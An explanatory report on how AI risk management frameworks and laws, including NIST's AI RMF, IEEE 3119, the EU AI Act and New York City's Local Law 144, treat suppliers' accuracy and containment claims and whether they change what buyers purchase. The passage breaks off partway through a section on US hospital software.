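# How AI risk management frameworks treat suppliers' capability claims, and whether they change what buyers do

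## What suppliers claim about AI, and where buyers meet the claims

An AI risk management framework is a written set of practices for finding, measuring and reducing the harm that an AI system could do. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups publish these frameworks, some as advice and others as law. Most organisations that use AI buy at least part of it, so much of what they know about a system's abilities and limits comes from the company selling it. Some frameworks have buyers ask suppliers for documents, some call for tests or audits, and some punish false claims. These measures don't necessarily change what buyers do, because they can add work to a purchase without affecting what is bought.

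### From developer to buyer

Few organisations build a whole AI system themselves. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes an ordinary customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the underlying model, another hosts it, a third adds safety guardrails and specific knowledge, and users shape its behaviour further by chatting with it. The company that builds the model is the developer. A vendor sells a product built on its own or another company's model, and "supplier" means either one where the difference does not matter. The buyer is the organisation that pays for the system and uses it, which EU law calls a "deployer". One firm can hold two roles. OpenAI is a developer to a start-up that builds on its GPT models and a vendor to a company that subscribes to ChatGPT.

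*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) reports that whoever makes a component, such as a model or dataset, usually knows which components feed directly into it, sometimes those a step further back, and rarely the rest. The paper gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, and the app's maker trains it further on records from two hospitals. If some of those records were already in the original model's training data, the app might be overconfident on those cases, and its maker would not know to look for the problem. An update to the original model can also break the app, and the app's maker may have no way to undo the damage.

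The buyer is one step further from the underlying model than the vendor. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed vendors that sell AI to US local governments. The vendors often explained that they could not answer questions about the models their products use, even when they were willing to. The supplier also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. But the buyer knows its own users and work better than anyone upstream, and no performance claim can be judged without that knowledge.

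### Claims about ability and claims about limits

A capability claim is a supplier's statement about what a system can do or how well it does it. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" on a disclosure form for US local governments that Kuehnert and colleagues studied. A containment claim is a supplier's statement that a system cannot act outside set limits or be put to barred uses. Another vendor wrote on the same form that it manages algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". If this is a limit on the product, it means that no output takes effect until a person has approved it, though the vendor doesn't say who reviews what. Developers often make both kinds of claim in a system card, a published report on a model's tests, abilities and safeguards.

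Capability claims and containment claims need different evidence. A capability claim is usually about an average, so a few failures do not refute it, whereas a single counterexample refutes a containment claim, which states or implies that a system "cannot" do something. Passing tests therefore gives only limited support for a containment claim. If testers try 1,000 times to push a system past a limit and never succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, even assuming that later attempts resemble the tests. A buyer who runs the system 100,000 times a month could then see about 300 failures a month. People who want to get round a limit also look for methods that the testers did not think of.

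### What "90% response accuracy" leaves out

Nobody can check a capability claim until it comes with a task, a dataset, a metric, a baseline and the conditions of use. The vendor's phrase supplies a number and half a metric. A buyer would still have to ask:

- What was the system responding to? Questions about opening hours and questions about eligibility for housing benefit are different tasks, and a wrong answer costs more in one than in the other.
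- Which questions were in the test, how many were there, who wrote them, and had the model already seen them in training?
- Who decided that a response was accurate? A reviewer might count a half-right answer as correct, or leave out the questions that the system declined to answer.
- What does 90% compare with? Staff with a search engine might manage 95%. For some tasks the baseline is embarrassing: if one benefit application in ten is fraudulent, a tool that never flags anything is 90% accurate.
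- Which version of the product did the vendor test, in which languages, and did a person correct the output first?

"Internal testing" adds that the vendor did the checking itself. That makes the statement a self-attestation, a supplier's own declaration with no outside check.

The number of test questions matters more than it may seem. Suppose there were 50 and the system got 45 right. The Wilson method, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes in its statistics handbook, gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

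$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share correct (0.9), $n$ is the number of questions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 50 questions the formula gives 0.871 ± 0.085, or about 79% to 96%. With 1,000 questions it gives 0.898 ± 0.019, or about 88% to 92%. If a rival product got 41 of 50 questions right, its supplier would advertise 82%, and the interval would run from about 69% to 90%. A buyer comparing 90% with 82% on 50-question tests has weak grounds for preferring either product.

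Both intervals assume that the test questions are a random sample of some larger set, and that the system will keep meeting questions from that set. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), which introduces a publication on the statistics of AI testing, formally separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider set of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A vendor's interval covers only questions similar to the vendor's own.

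In a hypothetical city, four-fifths of residents' questions resemble the vendor's test set, and the system gets 90% of them right. The other fifth are in a language the vendor never tested, and the system gets 60% of those right. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%, which is below the entire interval from the 1,000-question test. Testing on 10,000 questions of the original kind would only have narrowed the interval around a figure that does not apply to this city.

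### From a score to a job

Developers more often quote scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that anyone can run to compare results. A benchmark usually has a known dataset and metric, which avoids some of the problems above, but the score may still not show how well a system will do the buyer's job. Psychologists have long dealt with the same question about intelligence and personality tests. They call it validity, meaning how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score.

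*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. It starts with the claim and compares what the claim is about with what the test measured. The wider the gap, the more evidence the claim needs. Their policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which PhD-level experts score only 65%. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, since the test has no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to the claim that the model has graduate-level reasoning, although some developers have cited GPQA as evidence of something close to that.

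The form of validity most relevant to a buyer is predictive validity, which means that a score forecasts how the system will perform in use. Benchmark makers seldom design for it. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it does not cover every benchmark a supplier might quote today.

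Later work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same ability agree with one another and tests of different abilities give different results. The researchers faced a circularity, because few if any benchmarks have been validated and a new one can only be compared with others that may themselves be invalid. In 2026 comments on a NIST draft, Princeton University researchers drew on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models to argue that accuracy alone is insufficient. They called their findings preliminary but thought them consistent with reports from the field of a gap between benchmark performance and deployment results.

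Benchmark scores still have some value. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a test that is poor evidence of "reasoning" may be good evidence of a narrower ability, and that methods that raise scores across several benchmarks have tended to help on new tasks too. Scores also cost buyers little, which matters to those with no testing staff. This suggests that benchmarks can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but that choosing from it takes evidence closer to the buyer's intended use. *AI Validity Frameworks*, by the law firm Reed Smith, similarly recommends that clients ask suppliers for relevant benchmarks and then run pilots on real-world data.

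### Who makes the rule, and who does the checking

Frameworks come in four kinds, and they differ mainly in whom they bind.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known American example of voluntary guidance. NIST has also drafted more specialised voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), on how to run and report benchmark tests. It expects procurement specialists to be among the people who use such reports, and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

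A certifiable standard is a list of requirements precise enough for an auditor to check. Adopting one is voluntary, but an organisation must pass an audit to get the certificate. Buyers are most likely to come across ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI.

Suppliers must follow the laws that cover them, whether or not they want a particular buyer's business. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation. Laws against deceptive advertising apply to AI suppliers as they do to other sellers.

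A purchasing rule binds the buyer and affects suppliers only because they want the sale. US federal policy, for instance, places conditions on agencies that use high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Voluntary guidance can also become an obligation for everyone who bids if a city copies it into a tender.

Every framework relies on someone to check suppliers' claims. NIST calls the supplier the first party, the buyer the second party, and an independent body with no interest in their deal a third party. Governments have a separate role where regulation applies. A supplier may declare that its own product conforms and may run the supporting tests itself, but only a third party can certify the product, according to StandardsPortal, a website on standards and conformity assessment. Independent assurance is similarly a check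 of a claim by a body that neither made nor sells the system.

The value of an outside check depends on what was checked. ISO, the international standards organisation, writes standards but issues no certificates itself. It defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A management-system certificate means an auditor has found that the organisation follows a set way of working. The auditor may never have put a question to the chatbot, and the certificate does not show whether the 90% claim is true. An outside test of the model comes closer to checking that claim. The PYMNTS news report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST announced in July 2026, which scores models on data that developers cannot see, so they cannot train on the answers. Even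 then, the result applies only to the model, and the vendor's finished product, with its own instructions and documents, may do better or worse.

### Four rungs of purchasing effect

A purchasing effect is a change in what buyers do. Evidence of a small change is easily mistaken for evidence of a large one. The four levels below run from the least demanding change to the most demanding.

| Rung | What would show it | What merely resembles it |
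|---|---|---|
| Documents requested | Tenders or letters in which buyers ask for test results that they did not ask for before | A new questionnaire that a public body has published; a survey in which managers say they intend to ask |
| Contract terms changed | Signed contracts with an accuracy threshold, a right to audit or a remedy that earlier contracts lacked | A model clause on a website; a draft term that the negotiators dropped |
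| A different supplier chosen | Scoring records in which evidence about a claim changed the ranking | A winning bidder that happens to hold a certificate |
| A purchase refused or ended | A dated decision that gives the failed or unsupported claim as the reason | A contract that lapsed when the budget ran out; a pilot that reached its planned end |

The rungs rank the size of the change, and buyers don't have to climb them in order. An agency can cancel a contract without ever having asked for a document. A buyer can also collect documents for years and still buy what it would have bought without them, especially if nobody involved in the decision reads them.

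It is harder to show that a framework caused a change in buying than to show that buying changed. A buyer that switches supplier after adopting a framework may have done so because of price or a security team's objection. Good evidence therefore compares the same buyers before and after a rule, or similar buyers with and without it. Failing that, it needs a record in which the buyer gives its reason. Public bodies sometimes have to publish such records. A private company has no general duty to disclose that it turned a supplier down over a weak claim, so outsiders are most likely to miss refusals, which are the strongest effect.

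## What voluntary guidance tells buyers to do with a supplier's claims

A city that receives a bid promising "90% response accuracy" can get free advice on how to handle that claim. In the United States the usual starting point is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023. It is voluntary and open to any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. NIST added a companion on generative AI in 2024. In 2025 IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a standard on buying AI.

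### The framework in a buyer's hands

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under GOVERN, an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for them. Under MAP, it works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. MEASURE covers testing, and MANAGE covers acting on the results, including deciding whether to go ahead. The functions break down into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome in one or two sentences. MAP 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST adds that "Actions do not constitute a checklist", and an organisation may choose which subcategories to apply.

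If the city wanted a chatbot to answer housing questions, staff following MAP would write down who will use it, in which languages, how a wrong answer could harm a tenant, and how many errors the city will tolerate. NIST expects that work to support an initial decision on whether to proceed, before any serious testing starts. Under MANAGE 2.1, the city would also consider "viable non-AI alternative systems", such as a better web page or two more people to answer phones.

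Three categories in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework cover outside suppliers, each with two subcategories. GOVERN 6 calls for policies on third-party risks, such as intellectual property infringement, and for a fallback if a third party's high-risk system fails. MAP 4 covers the legal risks of third-party components and the organisation's own controls on them. MANAGE 3 calls for monitoring "AI risks and benefits from third-party resources" and pre-trained models. NIST has published a table that matches GOVERN 6 to the supplier controls in ISO/IEC 42001.

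The city could do everything in those six subcategories without asking whether the 90% is true. The passages that bear on that question are in MEASURE 2, and they don't mention suppliers:

- MEASURE 2.1 has the organisation document its test sets and metrics.
- MEASURE 2.3 wants performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)".
- MEASURE 2.5 wants the system "demonstrated to be valid and reliable", with a written record of how far the results generalise.
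- MEASURE 2.6 bears on containment claims. The system should be able to "fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond its knowledge limits.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for its other characteristics. For the chatbot, MEASURE 2.3 points towards testing it on questions from the city's own residents. If the vendor never tested the chatbot in one of the city's languages, MEASURE 2.5 calls for documenting that limitation.

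Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a system "is demonstrated" to be valid, but the framework doesn't specify who should demonstrate it. A vendor's internal test report might count if the test conditions were similar enough to the buyer's. MEASURE 1.3 limits who can do the testing only slightly. It calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". A vendor that follows the framework can therefore use its own employees from another team, and a buyer that accepts their report is accepting a self-attestation.

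### Advice on claims in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) applies the agency's general AI risk framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It attaches about 200 suggested actions to the framework's subcategories, and two of the actions deal directly with capability claims. The one under MEASURE 2.3 reads "Evaluate claims of model capabilities using empirically validated methods." The one under MEASURE 2.5 is to avoid extrapolating a system's abilities from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments".

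NIST explains in an appendix what it means by anecdotal. Developers have tested models on video games, intelligence tests and professional licensing exams, and a good result "does not guarantee" that the system is valid or reliable in the field concerned. An exam for lawyers can leave out skills such as reading a file or knowing when to ask for help, because a person who can answer its questions has usually learned them along the way. A model may be able to answer the questions without having those skills. A supplier's claim that its model passed the bar exam may be true, but a buyer who takes it to mean that the model can do legal work is making the extrapolation that NIST warns against.

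The same appendix says that jailbreaking tests, in which people try to get around a system's restrictions through prompts, may not systematically assess validity or reliability. NIST suggests testing regularly for ways around a system's safety measures.

"Empirically validated methods" are hard for buyers to find because few benchmarks come with good evidence that they measure what they are meant to. NIST partly acknowledges this, saying that current testing before deployment may be inadequate or mismatched to the setting. It offers its recommended practices for use until better methods mature. A small city is unlikely to produce a validated test of housing advice by itself.

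NIST tags each group of actions with the kinds of work it concerns. The procurement tag is on the actions for GOVERN 6.1 and MAP 4.1, which deal with contracts, intellectual property and data. The advice on capability claims is tagged for deployment, testing and domain experts. A purchasing officer who looked only for the procurement tag would miss the warning about anecdotal tests, and colleagues in testing might not see it until after the contract was signed.

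Other actions in the Profile could contribute to each of the four kinds of effect on purchasing, but each action leaves a decision to the buyer.

| Rung | Suggested action in the Profile | What the buyer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Documents requested | Review system cards and model cards for third-party models | Which results would be bad news, and what to do if the card omits them |
| Contract terms changed | Specify "quality standards", and include clauses that let the buyer evaluate the supplier's processes | What the standard is, and whether the right extends to testing the product |
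| A different supplier chosen | Consider performance on suites of benchmarks when selecting a model to adapt | How large a gap in scores should matter for this job |
| A purchase refused or ended | Set minimum thresholds for go/no-go decisions, and criteria for switching a system off | The numbers |

NIST also suggests that organisations reassess a third-party model after adapting it, or before using it for something the first tests did not cover. This applies to many purchases, because most vendors' products are adaptations of somebody else's model. It means that a vendor should retest the model it has adapted before quoting the developer's published score in its sales material.

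### A standard for the people who do the buying

IEEE 3119-2025 (IEEE, 2025) is a 177-page standard for procurement teams, especially in government. It covers commercial AI bought under a formal contract and divides the purchase into six stages: problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. According to IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, the scope planned in 2021 also included systems that governments build for themselves, but the published version leaves those out.

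The order of the stages helps buyers assess claims, because a team that has defined its problem first can check a vendor's figures against it. Separating "vendor" from "solution" also helps, because a solvent, well-run vendor with a sound privacy policy can still sell a chatbot that gives wrong answers about housing benefit. A team that gives the two a single score may overlook the product's faults because the company is good.

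Gisele Waters, who chaired the group that wrote the standard, told NASPO (2025), the association of US state procurement officials, that it contains more than 26 tools. The materials for IEEE's training course on the standard include risk registers, rubrics for scoring vendors and templates for monitoring contracts.

Waters warned buyers about free pilots, arguing that once staff depend on a product, the organisation cannot easily withdraw and may never have debated the purchase. A free trial can then become a contract without anyone deciding whether the vendor's claims held up.

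In Miller's example, a local government fitted refuse trucks with an AI system to spot potholes, and the system began sending back information on homeless encampments. The supplier may have described the system's purpose honestly. Only someone watching the output after the purchase would have found the problem, which is the argument for a monitoring stage.

Waters and Miller have an interest in the standard's success because they founded the AI Procurement Lab, which worked with IEEE on the training. Their account contains no figures on whether buyers who use the standard choose differently. Their book chapter discusses the challenges of testing the standard in a sandbox, a controlled trial setting.

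IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* describes the standard as aligned with NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. This is IEEE's own description, in an article that also advertises the training. The article makes vendors responsible for "ensuring transparency" in the later stages, but many vendors cannot see into the models their products run on.

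### No pass mark and no examiner

Neither NIST text sets a minimum score for a supplier's claim. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, and ignoring it carries no penalty. IEEE's public description of 3119 lists process requirements but mentions no minimum score or certificate, and IEEE, as a private standards body, cannot fine anyone.

The city example illustrates the case for leaving out the pass mark. The system there gets only 60% right in the language the vendor never tested, which lowers its overall accuracy from 90% to 84%. If staff measured that 84% on 400 of their residents' questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate would be about 80% to 87%.

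Three cities could make different decisions based on that result. The first wants a tool for opening hours and office addresses, has set its minimum at 80% overall, and buys. The second has set its minimum at 85%, so it declines, or pays for a bigger test because the interval extends above 85%. In the third, many residents speak the untested language. That city requires 80% in every language and declines because 60% is far too low. All three have followed NIST's advice, and all three may be right. A national pass mark of 85% would have denied the first city a useful tool, while a pass mark of 80% overall would have approved the product for the third. A fixed number would also become outdated as models improve, and it would give suppliers a target to train towards.

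In the same example, though, the city that wants the product also sets the minimum score, and it can do so after seeing the result. It can report the 84% and leave out the 60%. The Profile suggests breaking results down by demographic group, but nobody checks whether a buyer has done so. NIST asks for "associated measures of uncertainty" without any rule for using them, so a buyer may compare its threshold with either the measured score or the bottom of the interval, whichever gives the answer it wants. A city with no testing staff will probably skip the test and file the vendor's report under MEASURE 2.3.

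Some suppliers also advertise that they follow the framework. Because an organisation may choose which subcategories to apply, a vendor that wrote one policy and a vendor that tested its product thoroughly can both call themselves "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". This gives the buyer another self-attestation to check, one vaguer than the supplier's capability claims.

Much of this argument confuses the choice of a minimum with the procedure for testing against it. Differences between buyers are a good reason for each to set its own minimum, but not for leaving open who runs the test or whether the buyer must write its minimum down before seeing the result. Guidance could specify both and still leave every number to the buyer. The Profile goes part of the way by advising buyers to set minimum thresholds and review them when approving a deployment, but it has no step that requires them to set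 the threshold before seeing the result.

### Legal credit in Texas and Colorado

Voluntary guidance gains force when a government attaches consequences to it, for example through contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, has drafted a contract clause that borrows NIST's list of activities. A government can also pass a law that rewards those who have followed the guidance.

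The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. The state's attorney general enforces it. A defendant can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

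Texas therefore gives companies credit for following the document that contains the advice on capability claims, but two things limit how much this helps buyers. An inflated accuracy figure is not among the violations that the Act targets, so a supplier gains nothing under this provision by making its 90% figure more accurate. Substantial compliance is also hard to define for a text whose actions are suggestions, many of which do not apply to a given company. A court might look for a few well-documented policies, which would mostly produce paperwork, or it might ask whether the company evaluated its claims.

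Colorado's 2024 AI Act came earlier and applied more directly to purchasing, because it placed duties on deployers of high-risk systems, which are often buyers. As passed, it required deployers to run a risk management programme and named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging it. A company that found and fixed a violation could use compliance with either as part of its defence. Legislators then postponed the start from February to June 2026 and kept reworking the Act. The 2024 wording shows how a state can give NIST's advice legal weight for buyers, but it is no longer a safe guide to the credit that a company in Colorado can claim for following that advice.

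### A framework under revision

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. A year later NIST's online copy of the Core carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. Removing these references would affect several passages in the 2023 text, including GOVERN 3 on workforce diversity and MEASURE 2.12 on environmental impact. The subcategories on suppliers and validity contain none of the disputed terms.

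The Profile is more exposed to revision. NIST links each suggested action to one or more risks, but it links the action on contract clauses that let a buyer evaluate a supplier's processes to only one, "Information Integrity", which covers disinformation. If NIST removed that risk, it would have to link the action to another or drop it. Because the Texas Act refers to the latest version of the Profile, such an edit would also change what Texas rewards, without a vote by the state legislature.

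In April 2026, NIST proposed another profile, for critical infrastructure. Operators of power grids and water systems tend to buy under stricter rules than a city does for a chatbot, so a profile written for them could appear in tenders sooner than the general framework has. It cannot explain any purchase made before 2026.

It is unclear how many solicitations or contracts cite the framework, because nobody certifies its users and so there is no register to count. Surveys by consultancies and compliance software vendors are a poor substitute, because these firms sell help with adoption and because a respondent who reports using the NIST AI RMF may be using anything from one subcategory to all 72. A better count would take every AI tender from a set of public bodies, before and after January 2023, and separate those that only name the framework from those that award points for evidence under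 MEASURE 2. Even a tender that awarded points would show only that the buyer had asked for documents, unless the scoring records also showed that a bidder lost because its evidence was weak.

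## Laws that make suppliers document and declare performance

A vendor can follow NIST's framework without ever publishing a figure for how well its product works, but some laws remove that option. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are. New York City bars employers from using hiring tools that haven't been audited for bias, and a US health rule requires software developers to disclose facts about their predictive tools. South Korea instructs state agencies to favour products that have gone through certification or an impact assessment.

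### A CV-ranking tool under the EU's AI Act

Suppose a vendor sells employers a tool that ranks CVs and advertises "90% agreement with expert recruiters". The tool counts as high-risk because recruitment is one of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The vendor is the "provider", the Act's term for whoever puts the system on the market under its own name.

Article 11 requires the vendor to compile a technical file before the first sale. Under Annex IV, the file must include the tool's intended purpose, the origin of its training data, the metrics, the test logs, the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for particular groups of people. Someone responsible must sign and date the test reports. The file would supply most of the details missing from a bare "90%", but it is for regulators, and the employer has no right to see it. The vendor must keep it for ten years and hand it over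 to any authority that gives reasons for asking.

The employer gets the instructions for use instead. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. It also requires the vendor to declare the level and the metric in those instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include any known circumstances that could lower the accuracy and, "when appropriate", the tool's performance for specific groups.

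For the CV tool, the vendor would have to explain what "agreement" measures. It might be the share of CVs on which the tool and a panel of recruiters made the same decision about an interview. But Articles 13 and 15 don't expressly require a baseline, such as how often two recruiters agree with each other. If they agree on 85% of CVs, the tool's 90% might mean that it is very good, or that the recruiters saw its ranking before they decided. The vendor also has some room to judge whether it is "appropriate" to mention that agreement falls to 70% for applicants with foreign degrees.

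Article 43 then requires a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who does it depends on the product:

| Product | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, benefit decisions and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The maker alone |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition (point 1) | The maker alone, if it has fully applied the official EU standards; otherwise a notified body |
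| AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation that a government has approved to assess products under EU law. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns the high-risk AI systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to "internal control", a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (Springlex, 2024). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical file against the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches the file. The vendor therefore decides whether its own testing was sufficient, for example whether 50 CVs were enough to test the tool.

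The supplier makes this declaration itself, though it can be fined if the declaration is false. The Act's preamble gives the reason that professional certifiers know product safety better than the risks of AI, so outside assessment should stay narrow, at least at first. Makers of most household electronics also assess their own products, but their results are easier to check. Any laboratory can buy a kettle and repeat the electrical test, while repeating the recruiter test requires the vendor's CVs and the recruiters' decisions.

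After the assessment, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity (Article 47), taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and adds the CE mark (Article 48). If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. The CV tool's mark will have no number, so a buyer who knows the rule can tell that no notified body assessed the tool. National market surveillance authorities can inspect the file once the tool is on sale, and they may be the first people outside the company to read it.

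Article 26 requires the employer, as the buyer, to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and candidates about it. The employer must also make sure the input data suits the tool's purpose, as far as it controls that data. It does not have to check the declared 90% before paying. The clause that comes closest to forcing a buyer to refuse a product applies only to public authorities, which may not use an Annex III system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems, regardless of its accuracy.

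### What model developers must tell vendors

The CV tool probably runs on somebody else's language model. Article 53 deals with this by making developers of general-purpose models write documentation for the vendors who build on them. It must give a vendor a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

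- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system that can include it
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the size and format of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation

The list in Annex XII doesn't include test scores. A developer could supply every item on it without saying how often the model misreads a CV, but would then have to argue that the vendor still had a good understanding of the model's limitations. Developers of open-source models are mostly exempt from this duty. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties under Article 55 to evaluate and reduce large-scale risks.

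Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model developers to give documentation to the companies that integrate their models. This could help vendors like those Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed, who often could not answer questions about the underlying models, but it doesn't require developers to give the documentation directly to buyers. Article 25 goes a little further for high-risk products, requiring the vendor and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the vendor will get.

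Article 53 has applied since August 2025, so it is the only part of this chain that could already have affected a purchase. That purchase would be a vendor choosing between two models, and vendors don't usually publish their reasons. The Act as passed also delayed the Commission's power to fine model developers until August 2026, so a developer that sent thin documentation risked little in the first year.

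### Why the high-risk rules cannot have changed purchases yet

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III, such as the CV tool. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI embedded in other products.

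No vendor therefore has to declare accuracy, sign a declaration or add a CE mark under these rules today, and no buyer can have chosen a product because of them. A hospital that rejects an AI device without a CE mark in 2026 is following older medical device law. The effect of the new rules will still be hard to isolate after they start to apply in December 2027. The Act as passed exempted most systems already on the market at the start date unless their makers significantly changed the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early, and exempt and covered products will compete in the same tenders for years.

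Some buyers may have started asking for the documents anyway while they expected an August 2026 start. That would count as a lowest-level effect of the Act, but would be hard to separate from the effect of general interest in AI governance.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City already regulates tools like the CV ranker, and it makes the buyer responsible for complying. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars an employer or employment agency from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

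The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the ratio for a group is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a hiring tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. US federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.75 ratio and keep using the tool, though the ratio may be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

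The audit also does not test whether the tool finds good employees. A program that picked CVs at random would score close to 1 for every group. An employer could therefore have a clean audit for a tool whose "90% agreement" was invented.

*Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), is the best-known study of compliance. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

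The compliance rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers did, 9% if 200 did, and 5% if all of them did. The city's rules cover a tool only when its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the tool's ranking equally with everything else can conclude that it has no duty under the law, and it does not have to publish that conclusion. A missing report therefore does not show that an employer broke the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

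By early November 2024, researchers could find only 116 public audits across the whole city.

The state's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the December 2025 audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, found that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive enforcement and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective".

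RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide and so a weaker source, reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city agency had found one. The word "potential" matters because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty telling who was covered. But they were checking the agency's work, and differences in judgement alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

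The city agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, so enforcement may get stricter. During the period with data, an employer that ignored the law had little reason to expect a fine. The student survey and the Comptroller's audit both examined paperwork, and neither recorded whether an employer dropped a tool because of its impact ratio or chose a vendor because it already had an audit. Choosing a vendor for that reason is plausible, because the city lets several employers rely on one audit under certain conditions, and a vendor that has paid for an audit can offer it to customers. An employer can also avoid the audit by keeping the same tool and giving its score less weight in the decision, which might be good for candidates but doesn't change what the employer buys.

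### Facts about predictive tools in US hospital software

In US health care, the duty falls on software developers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is formally voluntary, but federal payment rules push hospitals towards certified products. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals. ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised around the turn of 2024, added AI to the programme.

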